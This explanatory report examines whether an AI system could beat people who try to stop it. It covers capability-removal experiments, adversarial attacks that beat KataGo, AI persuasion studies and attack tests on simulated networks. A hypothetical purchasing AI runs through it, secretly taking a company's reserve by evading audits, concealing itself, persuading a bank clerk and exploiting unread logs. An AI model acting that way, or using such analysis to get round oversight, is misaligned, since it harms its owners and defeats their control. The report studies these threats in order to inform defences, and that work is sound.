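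They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. It also kept more knowledge of the related subjects of chemistry and medicine than a model trained on text with those subjects filtered out along with biology. It needed 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of further training, the same as for the strictly filtered model, compared with 50 steps when a standard method had removed the biology after training.

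An earlier version of the method worked on a somewhat larger model. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers labelled just 20 words related to virology for a model with 700 million parameters. Removing the reserved part of the model made it worse at predicting hazardous biology text in general, and much less so at predicting other text, even after some retraining.

Shilov and colleagues tested only very small models, and they measured how well the models predicted text rather than what people could do with the models' help. They also expect their method to share the filter's weakness when a user supplies the missing facts. The method's practical advantage is that one training run produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

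### A model held back on purpose

Harmful knowledge is easier to leave out in biology than in computer security. A general assistant can do most of its work without knowing how viruses spread between mammals, but repairing programs and attacking them draw on much of the same knowledge. In April 2026, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes in its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's skill at cyberattacks, but it does not describe the method.

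The models' programming skill, meanwhile, improved considerably. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. If skill at attacks always rose with skill at programming, Opus 4.7 should have been a better attacker than Opus 4.6.

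The next table compares four models on two tests of attacking skill. In the first, a model gets a description of a known flaw in real software and has to trigger it. The second is the Firefox test described earlier, which leaves out some of the browser's defences. All figures are percentages, measured without the filters Anthropic applies to the models for customers.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
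|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the known flaw at the first attempt | 67 or 74 | 73 | 79 | 83 |
| Got at least part of the way to a Firefox exploit | 23 | 35 or 45 | 69 | 87 |
| Completed a Firefox exploit | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 71 |

The figures for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come mainly from the system card that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8 in May. Those for Opus 4.6 come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 4.7 card. Two cells hold two numbers because the sources differ. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.6 scored 74% on known flaws, while *Section 3*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview card, reports 67%. He also puts Opus 4.7's rate of partial success on Firefox at 45%, while Anthropic's later card puts it at 35%.

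Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 hardly differ in how often they complete exploits. The Firefox test has 250 attempts, so the success rates of 0.8% and 1.2% represent two and three successes. Anthropic seems to have got what it wanted, a model that is better at programming but no better at breaking into software.

Partial successes, however, rose by at least half between the two models, on either account. Opus 4.7 seems to have become better at the early steps despite Anthropic's efforts. As in the earlier ten-step example, a model can improve at each step and still finish hardly any exploits, so the bottom row of the table might have been just as flat without those efforts.

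The test on known flaws can't settle the question either. Opus 4.6 appears to have scored 74% in one run and 67% in another, and its successor scored 73%. The successor was therefore one point worse or six points better, depending on the run, and both differences are smaller than the seven-point gap between the runs.

To isolate the effect of trying to reduce Opus 4.7's attacking skill, Anthropic would have to compare the model with a copy trained identically except for that attempt. None of the other three models is such a copy. Opus 4.6 is older and weaker at programming. Mythos Preview is far stronger in general, which Mowshowitz attributes to its size, so its lead in attacks doesn't measure how much skill Opus 4.7 lost. Outsiders can't run the comparison on a smaller model because Anthropic has not published the method. Anthropic also claims rather little, saying only that it "experimented"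 with reducing the skill.

Opus 4.8 arrived about six weeks later and was again better at programming. It completed 22 Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, against three for Opus 4.7. If Anthropic had dropped the attempt by then, the jump would suggest that it had worked while it lasted. If Anthropic was still making the attempt, it had worked for one release at most. But the two models were about equal on Anthropic's separate test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software. Neither took control of a program, which Mythos Preview did for 12 targets.

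Claude Opus 5, a later model, offers a looser comparison. Anthropic describes it as general-purpose, says it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes whatever cyber skill it has to general gains. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that it matches Mythos 5 on many evaluations but is somewhat weaker at attacks, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, released afterwards, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. This is some evidence that a developer can keep a model's attacking skill below what its general skill would suggest by leaving out practice rather than removing knowledge. But the Mythos models are larger, and size may matter more for attacks than for everyday programming.

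In the meantime, Anthropic has relied on a cruder method, automatic filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block requests that look like attacks. Opus 4.8 triggered 1.0% of the known flaws with these filters on, compared with 78.8% without them. The filters keep customers from using the model's skill but don't reduce it. They also block some approved work, since even security testers can't use the model to write exploits unless they apply for an exemption.

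### What a filter can reach

Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues, though it had failed for others. Researchers who removed rude and hateful text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness from almost any text because it requires no precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is exact and appears in only a few documents, so the model can't learn it if those are removed.

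By that standard, planning is a very poor candidate for removal. Any account of how someone got something done teaches a little planning, whether it describes a military campaign or a kitchen renovation. Approved work also depends on planning, so even a perfect method of deleting it would leave a system unable to do its job. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies a similar limit for facts, because deleting a system's model of the things its approved goals depend on would also remove its competence at those goals.

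For the purchasing system, a developer could probably remove details of how to set up shell companies abroad, since buying paper never requires them. The developer would have to keep information about how payments clear, who can approve them and how long a transfer takes.

There is better evidence that facts can be removed selectively than that reasoning cannot. Several experiments have removed facts without much damage to anything else, but none of them tried to remove reasoning and failed. The filtered models could still draw the right answer from an unfamiliar passage, though that takes far less reasoning than planning a theft. Programming falls between facts and reasoning, and Opus 4.7's scores are too ambiguous to show which of the two attacks belong with.

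Hanson and Yudkowsky could each cite part of the result as support. A model without the content was no better than chance at hazardous biology, as Hanson would expect. Once someone supplied the content, the model used its general ability to apply it immediately, without special practice, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture.

Removing facts one subject at a time may also leave a harmful skill intact, because the skill need not depend on any harmful document. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that dangerous capabilities can emerge when a model combines pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. If a developer filtered out every account of embezzlement, the training data would still cover bookkeeping, banking hours and the habits of busy directors, and a model that is good at planning could use these to work out a scheme.

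The same work warns that removal can create blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a purchasing system that has never read about false invoices is less able to create them, but it is also less able to catch them, which its owners may well want it to do.

The open-book result matters more for a system that acts on its own than for one that only answers questions. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find a dangerous fact by searching the web, a person could have found it too, so the model adds little. That is a fair point about criminals who use AI, but it doesn't help the owners of the reserve, because their system could look up a fact it lacked and use it itself. They could cut off its internet access, but it needs suppliers' websites to do its work.

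Much of what an AI would need to know to resist people who try to stop it is not in any training data. By doing a company's purchasing, it learns which director answers the phone at weekends, how large a payment prompts a call from the bank, and how closely the accountant reads the monthly report.

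## What does an opponent add to the difficulty of a task?

The purchasing system may have learned which director answers the phone at weekends, but the directors can change the rota as soon as they suspect it of using that knowledge. A supplier's bankruptcy may cause just as much trouble, but it isn't meant to disrupt the system's plans.

### Bad luck and aimed trouble

Suppose a plan could go wrong in ten places, and the system can handle problems in nine of them. If a problem occurs in one place at random, the plan works nine times in ten. If an opponent knows the plan and causes a problem in the tenth place, the plan always fails. The system is equally skilled in both cases, but the opponent makes the outcome depend on the system's weakest point instead of its average strength.

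Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, has a compact way to write this. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the chance that plan *a* succeeds if *b* happens. When only obstacles stand in the way, each *b* has a fixed probability *p*(*b*), and the best plan succeeds with probability

max over *a* of Σ *p*(*b*) *u*(*a*, *b*), summing over every *b*.

Against an opponent who sees the plan and can choose any *b*, the best plan succeeds only with probability

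max over *a* of (min over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*)).

The figure for an opponent can't be higher than the figure for obstacles, because the lowest of several numbers is never above their average. It is much lower if every available plan has a serious weakness. Ordinary work tends to leave such weaknesses in place. A fault that spoils one order in a thousand hardly affects the purchasing system's record, so its developers have little reason to fix it, but an opponent who finds it can use it every time.

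Few real opponents are as dangerous as the formula assumes. The owners may not know the plan, or may be unable to attack its weakest point. The system can also vary its plans to make them hard to guess, and an owner who picks one of the ten places blindly does no more damage than bad luck would. But unlike bad luck, owners can see what happened and try somewhere else the next day.

Some defences fall between an obstacle and an opponent because they are meant to stop the system but don't respond to what it does. For example, the owners may set a spending limit to prevent misuse and then forget about it for years. The system can work out how to get round that limit much as it would work out a supplier's ordering rules.

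### A rating is always a comparison

Chess players measure skill with a formula that includes the opponent. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player A with rating *R*_A who meets a player B with rating *R*_B has an expected score of

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding a thousand points to both changes nothing. A player with a rating of 2,000 can expect to score 91% against someone at 1,600 and 9% against someone at 2,400. No rating, however high, implies victory until one knows the opponent's.

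Statisticians use almost the same formula for tests without an opponent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fit a model in which an AI's odds of completing a software task depend on its ability minus the task's difficulty. Replacing the difficulty with an opponent's rating gives Elo's formula, apart from the choice of scale. The important difference is that a task's difficulty stays the same, so a system that improves will do better on it, whereas an opponent may improve too. If the company uses a better model for purchasing and its auditors use the same model to check the invoices, the purchasing system's test scores will rise but its lead over the auditors may not.

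Elo's formula also leaves out the starting position. Chess ratings come from games in which both players begin with the same pieces, and a strong player who starts without a queen may lose to a much weaker one. The purchasing system starts with the passwords, while the owners have legal title to the money and can switch the system off. Even a large lead in skill isn't enough to predict who would win from those positions.

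### How long tasks go wrong

The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face break-in. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR gives software engineers and AI systems the same tasks, records how long the engineers take, and fits a curve to the systems' success rates at each length. The time the AI takes doesn't count. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January. For 29% of them, METR has no valid measurements and uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes, as Nguyen and Fithian explain.

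GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, gives a newer measurement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

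A horizon of 8 hours raises a puzzle. If a system can do one day's work, why can't it do two days' work by doing one day's work twice? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that every additional hour brings another chance to fail. If that chance is the same in every hour, a system with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

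*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also implies that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth.

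Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number per system instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

### Is the failure rate really constant?

Later results fit the formula less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, equivalent to 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). The failure rate is constant if *k* = 1 and falls during a task if *k* is smaller. He found that *k* was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for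 people. In February 2026 Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his claim of a constant rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since provided figures for real research work. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate per hour of task length were constant, doubling the length would have reduced 46% to about 21%.

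But an average can fall slowly even if the failure rate within every task is constant. Suppose that at three hours the agents succeed 80% of the time on half the tasks and 12% of the time on the rest, which averages 46%. Doubling the length of every task squares both success rates, to 64% and about 1%, so the average falls to 33%, close to what OpenAI measured. The company's tasks do differ a lot in difficulty, as its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

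Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kinds that METR and Hamilton fitted, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs instead. If every task has its own constant failure rate, and tasks of all lengths vary in difficulty to the same extent, then two runs of a task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. If both succeed more often than that, the rate rises as a task goes on.

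Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In an older release of the data, the rate appeared to rise for the five strongest models. The newer release is less clear, since the result disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks with measured human times. A rising rate could mean that errors pile up, or only that long tasks are harder for an AI than expected from the human times. The paper is a single-author preprint whose assumptions can't be checked with METR's data, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation.

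The choice of curve often matters little. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds that a constant rate and METR's curve rank models similarly on a large collection of mathematical puzzles. But the choice matters a great deal when a system has to be very reliable, as it would if it had only one chance to take the money. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve implies, and that the data don't show which to prefer.

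None of these curves measures performance against an opponent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warnings that its tasks involve no other autonomous agents, that competing with such agents would probably make tasks harder, and that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes.

### Forty hours to take the reserve

This example uses invented numbers to show how much opposition could matter. Suppose the purchasing system would need 40 hours of skilled work to move the reserve somewhere the owners couldn't reach it, and that its horizon for this kind of work is 16 hours. That horizon is a little above the estimate for Opus 4.6 and well below the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose also that owners who are watching for trouble have a 50% chance of noticing within any 10 hours of the work.

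| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One try, nobody looking | 2^(−40/16) | 18% |
| Five independent tries, nobody looking | 1 − (1 − 0.177)^5 | 62% |
| One try, owners looking, any failure final | 2^(−40/16) × 2^(−40/10) | 1.1% |
| 100 independent tries at 1.1%, no alarm after a failure | 1 − (1 − 0.011)^100 | 67% |

The 18% is based on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant and that a horizon measured on software applies to fraud. Using Hamilton's *k* of 0.6 instead of a constant rate would raise it to 30%. The rise to 62% depends on failure having no consequences, which is often true of approved work. If a program crashes, the system can correct it and run it again.

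In the third row, the system must avoid making mistakes and being noticed by the owners for the full 40 hours. Becoming more skilled at the work would not be enough to make success likely. A horizon of 40 hours instead of 16 would raise the chance of success from 1.1% to only 3.1%, and a system that never made a mistake would succeed only 6% of the time. To do much better, the system would have to become harder to notice or finish sooner.

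The same row is based on the assumption that the risk of detection depends on how much work the system does, as it would if every forged document might arouse suspicion. If the owners only glance at the bank balance now and then, the risk depends instead on how long the system takes. A system that could do 40 hours' worth of human work in two hours would then succeed about 15% of the time, because the owners would have little time to notice. Speed doesn't affect METR's measure, but it could be a great advantage against an opponent.

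In the last row, the result reverses although the system is no more skilled. Each try still has only a 1.1% chance of success, but the bank's software rejects failed tries and nobody reads the log, so the system can keep trying. If the owners learned enough from each failure to halve the next try's chance of success, the system would succeed only about 2.2% of the time, even with unlimited tries.

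Independent tries are also hard to get. The company might run a hundred identical copies of the system, but they would have the same blind spots. If one doesn't know that the bank rings a director about large transfers, the others probably don't either. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the length of the task, that figure would have been about 60%. If the copies always all succeeded or all failed together, a hundred would have the same 1.1% chance as one. The real chance would be somewhere between 1.1% and 67%, and it would be higher if the copies tried plans with different weaknesses than if they all tried the same plan.

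### What happens after a failure

The difference between 1.1% and 67% comes from how much a failure sets the system back. For a real company, several features of the situation determine the size of this setback and which side it favours.

- Can anyone see the failure? A bank clerk who doubts a signature may ring a director, whereas a website that rejects a payment may only add a line to a log. Paying someone to read the log could protect the owners more than a slightly better lock.
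- Do the owners learn from it? If they cancel a suspicious payment but leave the system's access as it was, the system has had a free try and knows more than it did before. If they also change the passwords and call in an auditor, its next try will be harder.
- Can they undo the harm? If the bank can recall a transfer, the system has to hold on to the money as well as take it, and now the owners are the ones with many tries. With a 10% chance of recovering the money each week, they would fail for a whole year only 0.4% of the time. If the system has already spent the money on something they can't return, one success is enough.
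- How many times must each side succeed? If there are twenty separate ways to take the money and the owners block each one with 99% reliability, there is still an 18% chance that at least one is open. This is the sense in which an attacker needs to succeed once and a defender every time. But if the system must get past ten checks in a row, each of which catches it half the time, it will succeed about once in a thousand tries, and the owners need only one check to work.
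- Who moves first? A system that acts before the owners suspect anything gets the benefit of surprise. Owners who require a second signature before they install the system have limited what surprise can achieve, but the system can then study that rule every working day.

Opposition can make one harmful goal harder than another, even in the same company. Taking the whole reserve is easy to notice, the bank may be able to reverse it, and the owners will keep trying to get the money back. Small false invoices may go unnoticed, and a rejected one looks like a clerical error that nobody needs to investigate. A system far too weak to take and keep the reserve might therefore steal a fair amount through invoices.

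### Avoiding the contest

A serious objection is that a sufficiently superior system would never enter such a contest, because it would act unnoticed or reveal itself only once its owners could do nothing about it. Until the owners find out, they are little more than obstacles to the system, however intelligent they are, so its skill at approved work becomes a better guide to what it could do.

But the system then needs to be very good at concealment instead. In the example above, it has an even chance of going unnoticed for 10 hours. To have a 90% chance of going unnoticed for all 40 hours, it would need an even chance of going unnoticed for about 263 hours, 26 times as long. It would also have to avoid mistakes that reveal what it is doing, including in tasks it has never practised.

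Success at concealment also depends on the difference in skill between the system and whoever is checking, as in Elo's formula. A tired accountant may miss a false invoice that a program might catch by comparing every invoice with a delivery note. The owners can catch the system without suspecting it, because routine audits check for missing money even when no one thinks any is missing.

A system that is better at purchasing might also be better at concealment, but the quality of its purchasing doesn't establish that. Some goals also can't stay secret for long. If the system is secretly keeping the reserve from its owners, they will find out when they try to spend it. By then it may have moved the money beyond their reach, in which case it has won by hiding. If the money is still in the company's account, hiding has only delayed the contest with its owners.

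## How do AI systems perform when someone resists?

The contest between the purchasing system and its owners is imaginary, but researchers have tested AI systems against real opponents in board games, conversations and on computer networks. The results depended heavily on what each opponent knew about the system and what the rules allowed them to do in response.

### Bad players who beat the best one

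KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, and it looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. Each position it examines is one *visit*, and more visits make it stronger. With 4,096 visits per move, it is far better than any human player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. They could show KataGo's network any position and see how it responded, but they couldn't see its internal settings. KataGo did not change during the training.

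1. An attacking program started out playing at random. It played game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that trains against itself assumes instead that its opponent thinks as it does.
3. It began with early, weaker versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that looked further ahead.

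The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It got KataGo to end games when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

So they trained a second attacker against the corrected program, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

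The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is not good at Go and loses to amateurs. Elo ratings cannot describe these results, because they give each player one number and so rank all players in a single order.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo player on a public server, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost certainly beat anyone. Wang and colleagues needed about 14% as much computing to find the weakness as KataGo's own training had taken, but a person could then use it without any computing.

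### Repairs that stopped only the last attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the repaired version, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would last. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised more than twice as much against the ring. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other, and built a new program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. In each case, they trained a new attacker against the finished program.

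| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two results come from Wang and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the later work, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rates don't show whether KataGo became safer from one version to the next. All seven attacks used some form of the ring. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones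 for no reason.

The repairs did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender beat nearly every attacker it had already met. A newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking a known attack also took relatively little computing, since the attacker's side of the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defender's. But the defender learned to stop each version of the ring without learning what the versions had in common. People see the resemblance easily, and a strong player can teach a novice to avoid all of them.

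These experiments are more than two years old, but newer work on other games supports the same conclusion. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) directly measures the difference between bad luck and opposition. Small agents that had trained against themselves, mostly at simplified poker, had to keep playing while some of their possible moves were removed, either at random or by an adversary. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over chance grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 possible states to 4.8 times in a game with 5,531. Extra training did not help the agents recover.

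The purchasing system's owners can take away its options by cancelling a password or closing an account, which a Go player cannot do to an opponent. Losing options hurt the poker agents' play most at the most important points in the game. If the same is true of the purchasing system, its owners would do better to withdraw the one permission that a plan depends on than to restrict many permissions slightly.

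The Go results show that a system can be stronger than every ordinary opponent and still lose to one who has studied it. For the company, this is encouraging if it is the owners who study the system. They can run a copy of it in a mock company as often as they like and look for situations where it blunders.

A weakness found this way may not last, since the next version of the system may not share it. KataGo was also unusually easy for the attackers in Go to study, because it did not change how it played from one game to the next. A system that detected it was losing in a familiar way might change its plan. Tseng and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, that researchers next try defences that update during an attack.

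### Debate champions and fundraisers

If the owners asked the bank to hold a payment, persuasion might be the system's best way to get it released. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners.

In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. As a baseline, other listeners chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuading AIs, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved listeners' ratings on average about 13 points more than the baseline conversations did.

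| Human persuaders | Number of people | Shift above the baseline (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which positions to argue, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

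Hackenburg and colleagues then had 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they were about one point more persuasive, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5). The AI stayed about four points ahead.

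Studying the opponent worked in Go but not in the persuasion experiments, perhaps because the rules differed. Wang's attacker played against KataGo, so it could exploit KataGo's mistakes. In the conversations that counted, the debaters and the AI never spoke to each other but tried to persuade different listeners, so a debater who spotted a false claim in the AI's arguments couldn't point it out. The experiments compare how persuasive each was alone, so they don't show what happens when a listener hears both sides.

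The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did about as well as the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

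In the fourth experiment, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Conversations with canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per listener than an unrelated chat did, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

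### A willing listener and a warned one

The listeners were paid volunteers, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Disagreement alone did not protect them much from being persuaded. Of those who disagreed with the position at the start, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

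But disagreeing with someone is different from trying to stop them, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people who were trying to stop the AI. Their participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and nobody had warned them that their partner might be lying. Suppose instead that the owners have told a bank clerk that their purchasing system is trying to move money without permission. She has a reason to distrust whatever it writes, and she can stop reading or call a director to check.

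Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' findings suggest that the clerk might still be vulnerable. Listeners were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up. The paper also cites earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. However, the owners warn the clerk that the writer wants to deceive her, which readers can't learn from a label that only identifies who wrote the message.

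Procedure may protect the clerk better than scepticism. If the bank won't release the payment without a director's signature, persuading her isn't enough to obtain it. She could also insist on short messages and answer them the next day. In the experiments, the AI was more persuasive than the debaters, but limits of this kind reduced it to their level.

The fading of the effect would help the owners when the system needs people to stay persuaded, but not when brief agreement is enough. The system needs a clerk to agree for only a few minutes to get one payment released. To keep a group of employees on its side for a year, it would have to keep persuading them while the owners talked to them too.

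### Thirty-two steps with nobody on guard

Many of the most striking results on attacking skill come from *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that these would take a human expert 20 hours.

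AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, a difference between three and six could be luck. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

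The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that these networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In July it said its ranges still lacked all three, though it had said it was working on defended ones.

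An attacker that made no mistakes would get through all 32 steps only 19% of the time if a defender had a 5% chance of catching it at each step.

Because the tests have no alarms, their scores also can't show that a model would fail against a guarded network. Noise doesn't lower a model's score, so trying a hundred passwords in a row is a sensible approach in these tests, even though it would work very badly against a guarded network. A model told about the guard might choose a slower, more careful plan, and tests without a guard don't measure how good that plan would be.

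### The same network with a defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested an attacker run by a language model with and without an opponent. The attacker first faced several undefended networks and took between 41% and 100% of its targets, depending on the network. The researchers then put a second AI agent on some of the same networks to strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond to them.

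Researchers tried three ways to place the defender: one agent guarding a single machine that the attacker would probably have to pass through, an agent on every machine, or one agent with administrator access to the entire network. The most effective arrangement cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines. In an exercise that imitated a military intelligence network, the attacker took all 16 machines without the defence and none with it. The defence was less effective in an exercise based on a large business, where the attacker progressed about three times more slowly and took 45% fewer machines.

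Language models ran both sides, so the large drops can't be due to a more advanced kind of opponent. The defender had a much better starting position because it worked for the network's owners and could change passwords or close openings without breaking in anywhere. The purchasing system's owners would have a similar advantage if they kept administrator access, but would lose much of it if they had given that access to the system.

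Results from a smaller model, alias2-mini, show the value of position even more clearly. As an attacker, it took none of the targets on one set of networks and only 1 of 27 on another. As a defender on the first set, it did as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In the business exercise, it detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but still failed, because it did not replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender at all. A weak model can apparently defend well enough when the job is mostly blocking access, but not when it has to make good decisions during the attack.

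The drop to zero in these experiments is weaker evidence about adaptive opposition than it seems. If a defender repairs every machine in the first few minutes, the attacker may fail because the network is harder to attack, even if the defender never responds to the attacker's actions. Researchers could separate the effect of early repairs from that of active responses by letting a defender strengthen the network, then removing the defender before the attack. On the networks with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker also had only an hour, which favours any defence that causes delay. Most of the researchers who ran the experiments work for two cybersecurity companies, one of which supplied the military and business exercises.

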